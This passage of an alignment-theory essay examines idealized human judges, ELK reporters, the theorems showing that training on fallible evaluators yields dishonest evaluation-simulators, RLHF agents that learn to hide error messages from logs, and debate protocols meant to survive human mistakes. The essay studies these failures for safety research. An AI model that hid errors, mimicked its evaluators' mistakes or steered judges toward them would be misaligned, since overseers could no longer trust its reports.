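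This is a bigger problem for the criterion than for the test. If correctness is defined as what judges in conditions C would endorse, a single wrong answer that they would endorse refutes the definition. Judges used as a test can make occasional mistakes and still track faithfulness. A finite list of conditions could therefore fail as a definition and still be a good guide to recruiting and teaching judges, as long as the remaining mistakes are rare and a model cannot learn to exploit them.

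### Wright on whether judges create or detect the facts

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. Socrates thinks the gods love these acts because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them. Crispin Wright generalised the disagreement in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). He distinguished qualities that people's best judgements determine, such as colour, from qualities that those judgements only detect, such as shape. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains the method step by step.

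The same question arises about translation. Ideal judges might endorse a translation because it is correct, or it might be correct because they endorse it. They could conceivably be wrong only in the first case.

Wright's method starts with an equation of the form

C → (x is F ↔ S judges that x is F)

For colour, the conditions C are ordinary. An attentive observer with normal eyesight and the relevant colour concepts looks at a surface that is in full view, not too far away, and lit as it would be outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. Wright chose normal conditions over ideal ones because "ideal" conditions would just be those that lead to correct judgements, which would make the equation trivially true. Wright therefore requires that the conditions be specified *substantially*, which excludes one side of the dilemma.

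Wright also required that C not assume any facts about the quality in question, and that anyone with the concept be able to see that the equation is true just by thinking about it. Finally, there must be no better explanation of why the equation meets these requirements than that judgements determine the facts. For example, people's judgements about their own pain may be infallible, but this could be because people are directly aware of their pain, rather than because the judgements create it.

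Shape, unlike colour, fails the test. To judge by looking that a surface is square, a person has to view it from several positions, and its shape must stay the same while she moves, so the conditions assume a fact about its shape. Wright thought using several observers at once might avoid this. The deeper problem is that measuring the sides and angles takes priority over looking, and people know only from experience that the two usually agree when done carefully.

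Correct translation looks more like shape, at least for narrow questions. If "learning the AI's world model" includes matching it to human words, the conditions already assume facts about which translations are correct. If it doesn't, a judge could predict videos perfectly and still match "diamond" to the wrong thing. To find out whether people who study a neural network for years end up matching words to it correctly, someone would have to compare their verdicts with other evidence, such as what happens when researchers alter parts of the network. Thinking about the phrase "correct translation" would not be enough. If the evidence went clearly against the judges, they should change their minds.

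A defender might answer that "correct translation" is a technical term and that people may define it however they like. They may, but the owner asked about the diamond because she wanted to know what the predictor had worked out. If the definition allowed "the diamond is still there" to be correct when the predictor represents it as gone, she would have no reason to want correct translations.

If judges only detect correct translations, their gullibility does not change which translations are correct. This gives the defender a simple reply to the evidence on human error, but it means the judges' endorsement no longer defines correctness. Correctness would then have to be defined by something else, presumably the relation between the predictor's states and human concepts, which Christiano and colleagues could not specify in general. Endorsement more plausibly settles questions that depend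 on what people value, such as whether the mirror-image dog is healthy.

The position of C in Wright's equation also matters. Imagine a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room. Someone has to turn on the light to judge its colour properly, but the chameleon then turns green, so an observer in good light would judge it green even though it is red now. To avoid this mismatch, Wright put the conditions at the front of the equation, so that it compares the judgement with the colour only while the conditions hold.

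A defender of idealized endorsement can't do the same. Nobody will have spent five years studying the predictor before tonight's question about the diamond, so the standard has to be about what judges *would* say, which makes it vulnerable to cases like the chameleon's. For example, if the owner's concept of a diamond changes as she learns the AI's world model, then making her an ideal judge has changed the question she is answering.

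### Reasoning errors and standards built from people's judgement

The philosopher Nelson Goodman held that rules of reasoning and particular inferences justify each other. People drop a rule if it leads to inferences they cannot accept, and drop an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to give up. Philosophers call agreement between the two reflective equilibrium, and in Goodman's view, rules and inferences that reach it need no further justification.

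Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, objected that bad rules can pass this test. Many gamblers think a number becomes more likely the longer it goes without coming up, and they would probably endorse that rule if asked. Henry Coppée taught it in the 1874 edition of his logic textbook, claiming that a face of the die missing from very many throws becomes almost certain to appear.

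In another of Stich and Nisbett's examples, 581 of 664 people who had a medical treatment recovered, as did 287 of 328 people who did not have it. The recovery rate is 87.5% in both groups, so the figures give no reason to think the treatment works. Yet many subjects given data like these conclude that it does, and point to the large number of treated people who recovered.

A follower of Goodman could reply that such people have not reflected enough, because a little teaching would change their minds. Stich and Nisbett agreed that it often does. They had talked people out of the gambler's rule by asking how one throw of the dice could affect the next. But they called teachability "a two-edged sword", because they had also made a few people doubt the correct view by arguing that a fair coin has to produce about as many tails as heads in the long run, so extra tails must follow a long run of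 heads. They stopped before converting anyone, "for obvious moral reasons".

A few conversations that ended early are weak evidence, and Stich and Nisbett did not test whether false rules are as easy to teach as true ones. They did have a reason to suspect that some false rules are easier to teach. If both parents are in the 95th percentile for height, their children will on average be somewhat less exceptionally tall. Most people expect the children to be about as exceptional as the parents, so the false rule sounds right to them.

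The following year, L. Jonathan Cohen defended human reason in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981). According to Stich's *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), Cohen held that a theory of how people *ought* to reason has to be built from people's intuitions about particular cases. A psychological theory of what Cohen called competence, people's underlying ability to reason, has to be built from the same intuitions in the same way, so the two theories must match. Experiments can reveal lapses of attention or memory, but these are errors of performance, like slips of the tongue, and do not show that the underlying competence is faulty.

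The defender of idealized endorsement argues in much the same way, blaming mistakes on the circumstances rather than the standard. Some of the experiments that Stich describes could even support Cohen. In one, P. C. Wason and P. N. Johnson-Laird showed people four half-covered cards and asked which covered halves they needed to see to check whether every card with a circle on its left half also had one on its right. Only five of 128 university students answered correctly. But in another experiment, where the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people solved a problem of the same form. One could say that people had the ability all along and that the abstract version kept them from using it.

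Another result is harder to explain as a performance error. People who had left out an essential card then saw what was under its cover. Many agreed that the card broke the rule but still insisted that they had not needed to see it. Anyone who defends Cohen by calling this a performance error should say what would count as faulty competence. Otherwise "performance error" will cover every mistake, much as "had not really learned the model" could cover every wrong endorsement.

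Stich's main objection was that people may differ in reasoning competence just as speakers of different dialects differ in grammar. Cohen would then have to say whose competence sets the standard. If each person's own competence is right for them, a stupid inference counts as good whenever it fits that person's way of thinking. If the majority sets the standard, and most people ignore regression to the mean (the tendency of very tall parents to have children closer to average height), then it is correct to ignore it.

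Stich preferred to rely on the considered judgement of experts, but he and Nisbett had already found a problem with defining justification that way. Someone who says all the experts are wrong may be foolish, but she is not contradicting herself. Stich and Nisbett concluded that to call a rule justified is to say it fits the practice of whichever people the speaker considers appropriate. Some disputes over which people are appropriate would then have no rational solution. In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich argued that reflective equilibrium cannot tell us which of several ways of thinking to choose.

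Not all of this applies to AI. Cohen relied on the intuitions of untutored people, so their mistakes were directly relevant. Idealized endorsement relies on people who have studied the AI's world model for years, so a student who falls for the gambler's fallacy isn't a counterexample to a claim about them.

The point about teaching matters more in the new setting, because the judges would have to learn almost everything they know about the AI from somebody or something. If different courses of instruction would lead them to endorse opposite translations, there is no single answer to what they would endorse "after learning the AI's world model". Requiring the teachers to be honest isn't enough, since Coppée was presumably sincere.

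Correct information may not be enough either. Stich describes an experiment in which people tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones and received made-up scores. The experimenters then told them the scores were false and showed each person the instruction sheet that had assigned their score in advance. People given high scores still rated their own ability much higher than people given average scores did. A list of ideal conditions would therefore have to cover any false information judges had received, even if it was later corrected, as well as what they know at the end.

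### Possible ways out

A defender could specify the conditions only partly, naming some that should help, such as more time, better tools and teachers with no stake in the outcome, and claiming only that judges become more reliable as these improve. Researchers could test this on a model with known contents by asking people the same questions after a week, a month and a year of study. Greater accuracy would support the claim, but greater confidence without it would count against the claim. Developers would also learn which conditions are worth paying for.

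"More accurate" then needs a meaning that does not depend on the judges. Defining the correct answer as whatever judges would eventually settle on as conditions kept improving may not remove this need, because nothing guarantees that they would settle on a single answer or that it would be faithful. Boghossian's 17,000 people, for example, agree with one another about the cow but are all mistaken.

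Another option is to use endorsement only to fix what a question refers to. Philip Pettit treats colour words this way, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On his view, "red" picks out whatever property produces sensations of red in normal observers under normal circumstances. That property can then determine whether something is red, even in light that would mislead everyone. Similarly, judges' endorsements in clear cases might pick out a relation between the predictor's states and English sentences, and that relation would determine the right answer even in cases that would fool every judge. The judges' gullibility in hard cases would then be irrelevant, and nobody would need to describe a perfect judge.

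Frank Jackson and Pettit warned that people's responses may fail to converge on any property, in which case such a word refers to nothing. In the SmartVault example, by contrast, more than one relation fits, since direct translation and human simulation match all the clear cases equally well. If the words refer to whatever best explains the endorsements, simulation may even be the better candidate. Christiano and colleagues observe that the human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", because people produced the training labels by watching videos.

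The owner can object that she was asking about the diamond, not about her own opinion. Her behaviour supports this, because she takes back her "yes" if the thief later confesses. She would have no reason to do so if she had only been asking what she would think after seeing the video. Pettit's account also gives weight to people's habits of correcting one another. But a reporter could predict what she would say after every discovery she will ever make. Its answers would fit all her corrections, and it would still report that the diamond is safe if the theft is never discovered.

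In the exchange about the data centre, Christiano took a third approach, reasoning from clear cases without a general standard. Christiano treated two things as fundamental, training methods, which people can run, and concrete stories about how those methods lead to disaster. Researchers could start from these and develop shared ideas of honesty along the way, as mathematicians develop shared intuitions by starting from agreement on what counts as a proof. Christiano and colleagues likewise say that whether a camera shows what is really in the room is not a "philosophically fraught" question.

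This is enough to show that a training method can fail, since that takes only one clear case, but not that a method works. In the stories, the author decides whether there was a thief, and everyone can see which answer is wrong. The owner of a real vault has only the video and the reporter's answer, so she has to rely on how the reporter was trained.

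## What training on human verdicts teaches a model

A reporter trained on people's answers is rewarded for matching those answers. If people make mistakes that a model can predict, the human simulator does best because, unlike the direct translator, it can copy those mistakes.

### Ten wrong labels in 10,000

Suppose the vault's owner labels 10,000 videos and gets ten wrong, each time because the fault in the camera's memory leads her to write that the diamond is there when it is gone. Training penalises a direct translator with an accurate predictor for disagreeing with those ten labels, but it doesn't penalise a human simulator, which agrees with all 10,000.

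The two reporters differ only in these ten cases, so only these labels can favour one over the other. If each reporter gives 99% probability to its own answer, the simulator gives each wrong label 99 times the probability that the translator does. An ideal statistical learner multiplies these ratios, so the ten labels favour the simulator by 99¹⁰, or about 10²⁰ to 1. The learner will end up with the simulator unless it began with an even stronger preference for the translator. Real training only roughly resembles this calculation, but it pushes in the same direction. More labels of the same quality would favour the simulator even more strongly, because 100,000 of them would include about a hundred wrong ones.

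Random errors would not have this effect. If the ten errors were scattered over all kinds of videos, the right label would still be the most probable one for every video, so predicting mistakes would not help a simulator. The owner is 99.9% accurate in both versions of the example, so the difference comes from whether her errors fall in cases that a model can recognise.

A model may recognise more human labelling mistakes than people expect. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article last edited in 2016, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined teaching an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of a webcam, and another presses a button when she sees a strawberry. She slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Her beliefs about strawberries don't explain that label, but an AI that knew about the peel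 could have predicted it.

Yudkowsky's general point was that a chain of causes runs from the strawberry to the labeller's judgement and then to the button. A concept tied to the end of the chain can account for everything earlier in it, including errors that a concept tied to the strawberry would miss. The concept that best fits the labels is therefore "whatever makes someone press the button". A plastic strawberry that fools the labeller would satisfy it, and so would a small robot that presses the button itself. Even a human simulator would fit the labels less well, because it would get the scarf wrong.

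Letting the AI experiment would not help. If it makes a plastic strawberry to find out whether plastic ones count, the labeller presses the button, and the AI takes that as a yes.

### Bad data or a bad inductive bias

Yudkowsky saw this as the essential difficulty with very advanced AI. An AI might learn about strawberries before it learned about the labeller's psychology, so the problem could appear after training had seemed to go well. Forbidding the AI to use its model of the labeller might not work, because it could come to rely on properties of the object so complicated that they amounted to a hidden model of what would fool her. Yudkowsky still thought the problem might be solvable, for example by capping the complexity of the strawberry concept once the AI had learned it well enough.

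Christiano and colleagues agreed that learning the direct translator requires, in some sense, zero systematic error. But they expected developers to find ways to fix or tolerate bad data, and they worried more about inductive bias, a learning procedure's tendency to produce one model rather than another when both fit the data equally well. The two reporters fit equally well when every label is correct.

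They used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, to show how this bias could favour the human simulator. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and infer objects from changes in these counts, such as one with five live cells that moves diagonally. A direct translator must contain the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A human simulator needs only the rules people use to infer objects from counts, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator may be both simpler and faster, and a procedure that favours simple or fast reporters would then select it.

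There was also a practical reason to start with inductive bias. A procedure that favoured the direct translator on perfect data would still favour it on very slightly imperfect data, and nobody could tell how much imperfection was tolerable until they had such a procedure. In the vault example, an initial preference for the direct translator stronger than 10²⁰ to 1 would outweigh the ten wrong labels.

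Christiano and colleagues described the disagreement as being about which part of the problem to work on first. But Yudkowsky's argument limits what a good inductive bias can achieve. If the error rate stays the same as more labels are added, the evidence for the simulator will eventually outweigh any fixed preference for the translator.

### Keeping errors within the margin

Christiano and colleagues proposed several remedies but did not test them experimentally. One was to penalise only clear mistakes. A judge compares the reporter's answer with an alternative, and the reporter loses a point only if its answer is unambiguously worse. The reporter then gains nothing from imitating people's arbitrary choices, such as how they word an answer. Forecasts are harder to judge this way. If the diamond stays in the room, a forecast of 10% may not be unambiguously worse than one of 90%. The researchers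 thought developers could avoid this problem by having the model generate many definite outcomes and counting them.

This does not help with confident mistakes. After a clean video, the owner would mark "the diamond is gone" as clearly wrong. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggested training another AI as a critic to point out ways she might be mistaken, so that she could decline to judge. She could decline often, as long as she still judged a reasonable number of cases confidently and was almost never wrong about them. They thought an AI that could predict both the truth and people's judgements could point out possible mistakes fairly easily. But a sophisticated AI might be able to make people doubt anything, and they hoped a technique such as debate between AIs would prevent this. The critic also has to disclose relevant facts, since all ten wrong labels would remain if it didn't mention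 the memory chip.

The more labels it takes to train the reporter, the lower the error rate must be. For 10,000 labels, Christiano and colleagues wanted a rate significantly below 1 in 10,000, so the owner's rate is more than ten times too high. Even at exactly 1 in 10,000, with independent errors, she would have only about a 37% chance of getting every label right. For a billion labels, their figure was 1 in a billion, which they thought might be achievable with enough care, though perhaps too expensive to apply to every label.

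Learning from fewer labels would make the target easier to reach, but some ways of achieving this could favour the human simulator. For instance, a reporter that shares parameters with the predictor can reuse what the predictor has learned about people. The reporter may also need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where direct translation is complicated compared with the predictor.

Developers could save effort by re-checking only the labels that matter most. They would take situations in which the two reporters disagree and estimate which training examples had pushed the model towards the simulator's answer. The ten memory-chip labels should stand out, and the developers could study them again or throw them away. This depends on an inductive bias towards the direct translator. Without one, the model might become a simulator even if those ten labels were removed.

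Correcting the labels also changes which simulator fits them. If a panel of engineers relabels the ten videos, a simulator of the owner no longer fits the data. A simulator of the engineers does, and it will give wrong answers wherever the engineers would.

### Honest agents and simulators of the evaluator

Friedl and colleagues turned this reasoning into theorems. They represented training with causal influence diagrams, in which circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow into a square means the agent has that information when it decides.

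In the main example, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but nobody measures it directly. The diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measurements but none from sunshine to the reward, because developers cannot reward an answer for matching a fact they do not observe.

Circumstances can change, for example if the AI starts receiving reports from a hotter country or the wind gauge jams. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every such change.

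To make their distinction between truthful and honest answers exact, they use one model for the world and another for the agent's beliefs. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y = y in the world. It is honest if, for every possible value ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations)

where the probabilities come from the agent's own model. The two can differ because the agent lacks information, like a football referee whose linesmen are only 99% accurate, or because its model is wrong, like a referee who has perfect linesmen but believes that someone has bribed them.

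According to Theorem 4.1, honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and observes enough to settle the question. The proof uses Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's result that if an agent's expected reward is always within δ of the best possible, the probabilities in its model are off by at most kδ, for some constant k. When the observations settle Y, its true value has probability 1 in reality, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − kδ. If kδ is below one half, the true value is the agent's best guess.

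This suggests that developers who cannot see an agent's beliefs could get it to be honest by rewarding true statements. That would often work even for an agent that makes mistakes, because its best way to earn the reward is to say what it thinks is most likely true. But in practice, developers can only reward agreement with an evaluator.

According to Theorem 5.1, if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Such an agent is an evaluation simulator, which is a human simulator except that the evaluator need not be human. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the most probable truth differs from the most probable verdict. In the memory-chip cases, for example, the diamond is probably gone but the owner will almost certainly say it is there.

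In the proof, the agent gets 1 point for matching the evaluator and 0 otherwise, so when it expects the evaluator to make a mistake, its best answer is the mistaken one. A robustly capable agent gives that answer. By the same reasoning as in Theorem 4.1, it also has an accurate model of the world, so it does not believe what it says.

A single learnable mistake in the human verdicts is enough to rule out the direct translator, but only because these agents get all the available reward. In the vault example, the direct translator scores 9,990 out of 10,000, so it does not count as robustly capable. Christiano and colleagues' margin of error depends on training that would allow a score of 9,990.

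The proof also doesn't establish how the agent behaves outside training. A reporter could translate directly except in the memory-chip cases, where it would copy the owner. It would score 10,000 and count as dishonest, but it would be much less dangerous than a reporter that simulated her everywhere. The inductive bias of a real training run would determine which of these it produced.

In Theorem 5.2, the evaluator is right throughout training but would be wrong in some situations outside it. For instance, an engineer might label ordinary code correctly but miss subtle faults in code designed to fool her. The theorem shows that a training strategy may then produce an evaluation simulator if the strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

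To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare a reward for giving the true answer with a reward for matching the evaluator. The same behaviour is best under both rewards as long as the evaluator is right. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator therefore does perfectly in training, so such a training strategy cannot rule it out. The agent gives a wrong answer when circumstances change and the evaluator makes a mistake.

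An agent that earns the full reward therefore cannot be honest if the feedback contains learnable mistakes. With perfect feedback, such an agent can be honest but might not be. Theorem 5.2 does not give the bad outcome's probability, which could be one in a million or close to certain.

Both theorems require the evaluator to be fallible somewhere. If an evaluator were right in all circumstances, simulating her would be the same as telling the truth. Defenders of idealized endorsement have this kind of judge in mind. But the labels come from actual people, so a model that learns to predict the labels is predicting those people's verdicts rather than the ideal judge's.

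### What the theorems leave out

Friedl and colleagues assume shared variables, so their theorems do not cover ontology mismatch or judges who have to learn an unfamiliar world model. This limit is not very reassuring, because a method meant to work for any AI also has to work for one that shares our concepts.

The proof of Theorem 5.1 also leaves out persuasion. In the proof, the evaluator's view of the right answer does not depend on what the agent says, so the agent can predict her mistakes but cannot cause them. An agent that explained its answers might also be able to cause mistakes.

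The assumption of indifference is easier for developers to avoid. If they penalised complicated or slow reporters, Theorem 5.2 would no longer apply. But the penalty might favour the wrong reporter, as it could in the Game of Life. It also would not protect against learnable mistakes, because Theorem 5.1 covers every robustly capable agent, regardless of how developers choose among them.

Christiano and colleagues suggested that, in practice, developers should train several reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm a person would not have raised is probably not simulating people. This reasoning fails if training gives any of the reporters an incentive to raise false alarms.

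Reading a model's internals is another way to avoid indifference, because two agents that give the same answers may compute them differently. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from such methods as possible future work. Christiano and colleagues thought reading the internals could be fairly simple if a single neuron represented the diamond. Researchers would still have to check that the neuron did not instead represent "a person thinks there is a diamond", perhaps by studying its connections to other neurons.

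The hard cases arise when a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the model's internals. A reporter can then more or less invent the structure that researchers hope to find, and somebody has to decide which interpretation is right. Christiano and colleagues thought that a complete set of rules for deciding this would be a plausible solution to ELK. Without such rules, researchers have to use their own judgement. If they make predictable mistakes and developers train on their verdicts, the researchers are fallible evaluators too, and the argument of Theorem 5.1 applies again.

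### Correcting for a judge's known errors

If developers knew how a judge goes wrong, they might be able to correct for her mistakes instead of preventing them. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this possibility for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of an AI's behaviour and training steers the AI towards the behaviour they prefer. The judge in their model sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses accordingly.

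Standard training ignores the human judge's limited view and so rewards whatever looks good to her. In one example, an AI installs two pieces of software and can hide error messages from the log she reads. If she is not suspicious enough of a log without errors, the AI learns to hide them. In another, the judge is too sceptical when the log gives no details, and the AI learns to add details she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues proved that when such training prefers inferior behaviour to the best available, the inferior behaviour must either make the judge overestimate the AI more, or sacrifice real value to stop her underestimating it, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to her.

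A learner that knew exactly what the judge believes after each observation could recover her values, except where different values would lead to the same feedback. For example, a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the AI was hiding errors. Suppose she thinks the two cases equally likely and her feedback implies an average value of 5. She might value both at 5, or value success without hiding at 10 and success with hiding at 0, or the reverse. A learner that concluded she values success with hiding at 10 would keep hiding errors, even though it knew her beliefs perfectly.

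Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated judges in four settings. Standard training did not produce the best behaviour in any of them, while training that took the judge's beliefs into account produced it in three. It failed in the fourth because of ambiguity about the judge's values. One of the three successes had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

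The learner doesn't need to know the judge's beliefs perfectly. If the judge's feedback leaves no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors about her beliefs lead to only small errors about her values, although this guarantee weakens as the feedback gets closer to being ambiguous.

People don't form beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore described a judge's beliefs in terms of the features she thinks she sees. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and gave positive feedback. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could count their approval as favouring grasping rather than hovering.

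One of Lang and Forré's examples is about a judge who rates computer code for security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose she values one unit of each at −10, −2, 1 and 3. The learner does not know these numbers, but it knows which features she believes each piece of code has:

| Code | Security holes | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
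| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Code D has a security hole that she missed. The learner can calculate from these ratings what she thinks of syntax errors, simplicity and validity. It learns nothing about how she values security holes, because she does not believe she has seen one, and it might infer that she likes them.

Suppose she also rates code E, which is valid and has a hole that she notices, at −7. Since validity is worth 3, a hole must be worth −10. The learner can then correct the value of D from 3 to −7, even though she never discovers her mistake. Lang and Forré proved that this kind of correction works whenever every combination of features that really occurs can be made by adding and subtracting multiples of the combinations she believes she has seen.

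To correct the value of D, however, the learner has to know that D contains a hole. The theorem assumes that the learner knows the true features of every piece of work as well as the judge's beliefs about them. In the vault example, the learner would already have to know whether the diamond is gone, which is what the owner wanted the reporter to tell her. With this method, the learner can infer what people want, even from feedback based on false beliefs, but it needs another source for the facts.

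Lang and Forré suggest that a large AI model might supply both the facts and the judge's beliefs, even if it doesn't use her concepts. They proved that the model's features are enough if they can represent every combination of values and feedback that hers can, and if her feedback then leaves no ambiguity. The model's features meet the first requirement if weighted sums of them reproduce both the true strength of each of her features and the strength she believes it has. The proposal is preliminary, and they hope it will lead to experiments. Developers using it would still need a reason to think that the weighted sum for "security hole" matched what the judge means by the term.

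## Oversight designs that assume judges will err

Correcting a judge's mistakes requires a source that already has the facts. Without one, developers can try to design a procedure that reaches the right verdict even when some of the people in it are wrong. If this worked, they could apply an idealized standard without finding or training an ideal judge.

### How debate uses a human judge

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue over an answer and a person decides which one wins. Suppose one of them, Alice, claims the diamond is in the vault. To investigate this claim fully, people might split it into ten smaller questions, such as whether anyone opened the door and whether the camera's picture is up to date. If they kept splitting each question into ten, after six levels they would have a million questions, each simple enough for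 a person to answer.

Nobody has time to answer a million questions about every plan. In a debate, one AI, Alice, answers the first ten, and another, Bob, picks one answer to dispute. Alice splits that question into ten more, Bob picks again, and after six rounds a person answers the one question that remains. If the camera's memory was supplying old frames, Bob can steer the debate towards the memory chip and end with a question the owner can check without knowing anything about memory chips, such as whether two frames taken an hour apart match in every pixel.

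The outcome is supposed to match what people would have concluded from all million answers. This verdict is only modestly idealized, since the people reaching it would have unlimited time but no better judgement on the final questions.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that debate requires two equally capable AIs with the right incentives, and that one of the AIs must be truthful. Expecting one to be truthful makes sense only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true. In 2020, Beth Barnes described "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater makes a flawed argument and the opponent lacks the computing power to find the flaw. Even without these problems, a debate ends with a person's answer, and the wrong side can win if that answer is wrong.

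### Letting one debater overwrite human answers

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, written with Benjamin Hilton at the UK AI Security Institute, Irving (2025) proposed a way to make debate tolerate some wrong human answers. The proposal treats people as an oracle, H, that answers questions with some randomness because people are not perfectly consistent. The full investigation is a machine, M, that can put questions to H. Debate is a shortcut to M's result, so that result has to be safe even though H is sometimes wrong. M can average out random errors by asking more questions, but to get around systematic errors it has to find different questions that people answer correctly.

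Few investigations are likely to be this robust. The proposal therefore assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, though nobody knows which ones. It also lets Bob mark questions that make up at most ε of μ. Whenever a person answers one of these questions in the debate, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

Alice can then win only if her argument still holds however Bob rewrites the marked answers. He could replace every mistaken human answer with the correct one, since humans err on at most ε of the questions. An argument that holds under every rewriting also holds under this one, so its conclusion follows from the correct answers too. Nobody has to produce the correct answers for the proof to work. This is close to what defenders of idealized endorsement want, and the sceptic's remaining question is whether ε is small enough.

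If μ gives equal weight to a million questions and ε is 1 in 1,000, Bob can mark 1,000 of them. Suppose Alice's argument is a majority vote over 3,000 questions, and people answer all of them in her favour. If Bob reverses 1,000 answers, she still wins 2,000 to 1,000. But if her argument needs all 3,000 answers to be "yes", he can defeat it by reversing one.

Irving's guarantee applies to debaters with unlimited computing power. In equilibrium, when neither debater can do better by changing strategy, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her claim is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. So a true claim with only fragile arguments will lose. The guarantee is less clear for real AIs, because a debater with limited computing power can mark only sets of questions it can describe efficiently, and people's mistakes may not form such a set. Irving suspected that something meaningful could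 still be said about this case, "but not with confidence".

Even an unlimited Bob would have trouble writing down his choices, because the full list of marked questions is too long for the debate to handle. Irving proposes saving a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to mark each question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff every time keeps earlier questions from influencing later answers, and developers can test him on questions drawn from μ to make sure he doesn't mark too many. But Cliff has to work out a strategy for the whole debate in advance, which could be very hard.

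### Which questions the error rate covers

Irving notes that μ could be either the questions people normally receive or the questions that trained debaters end up asking them. Suppose people err on 1 in 1,000 ordinary questions, mostly about obscure electronics. Debaters rewarded for winning may learn to steer towards these subjects, until 400 of every 1,000 questions they ask are ones people get wrong. The error rate has then risen from 0.1% to 40%, even though people are as good at answering as before. Irving therefore warns that a low error rate on ordinary questions "doesn't get you to safety".

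Whether Bob's rule helps depends on which distribution sets his limit. If it is the distribution of questions the debaters ask, an ε of 1 in 1,000 lets him rewrite only one answer in 1,000, even though 400 are wrong. Raising ε to 40% would restore the guarantee, but Alice's argument would then have to hold up after Bob rewrote 400 of every 1,000 answers. To win a majority vote, she would need more than 900 of the 1,000 answers to favour her at the start.

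If ordinary questions set the limit, Bob can mark the whole bad set and correct all 400 mistakes. But he could instead mark other questions that are equally rare in ordinary life. A debate about a memory chip might consist entirely of such questions. He could then rewrite all 1,000 answers and beat Alice even when she is right. The protocol would then reject false claims but might also reject nearly all true ones.

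Developers may not know the distribution of ordinary questions, but they can observe which questions trained debaters ask. They still can't tell from this how many of the human answers are wrong, and the questions may change as training continues.

### Setting ε without an answer key

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but many important questions have no ground truth to compare with people's answers.

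Dai also doubted that many claims have arguments robust enough to win. He imagined replacing the human with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and holding a debate about one program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant to that program, so Bob could rewrite all of them. Dai asked whether Bob can choose which answers to rewrite after seeing the question under debate. In the version with Cliff he can, because the snapshot comes after the question.

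Irving's reply was about how to set ε. One option was to put more effort into some of the answers, for example by giving a larger team of experts more time, and see how often the results differ from the original answers. If experts recheck 1,000 of the owner's answers and correct 30, her error rate is at least 3%. But if she and the experts are both wrong about another 50, the true rate is 8%, and the comparison misses those errors. Developers could check for this by hiring progressively better teams. If each team overturns more answers than the last, the estimate is still too low, but if the teams agree, they might only share a mistake. The comparison also requires knowing μ, which Irving acknowledged is hard.

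The other option was to choose ε based on what keeps the AI competitive. Developers would raise ε until the AI stopped making progress on the task, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing". If progress stops at 5%, they might settle on 4%. The guarantee then doesn't apply if people are wrong 8% of the time. This option gives developers as much protection as they can get without stalling the AI, but no reason to think it is enough.

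Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a more detailed theory of human error. He argued that tired people make mostly random mistakes, while manipulated people can make directed and predictable ones. Bob's rule allows for both, because Bob can rewrite his share of answers in any pattern. But manipulation can also make mistakes more common. If a debater discovers a misleading way to word questions, an ε that developers measured with neutral wording will be too low.

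### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Some later protocols require the argument itself to tolerate errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a 26% chance of finding one that doesn't qualify, even if he has no idea which they are.

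If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false one would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses. This avoids obfuscated arguments because Bob only has to understand the argument's structure and doesn't have to find the error.

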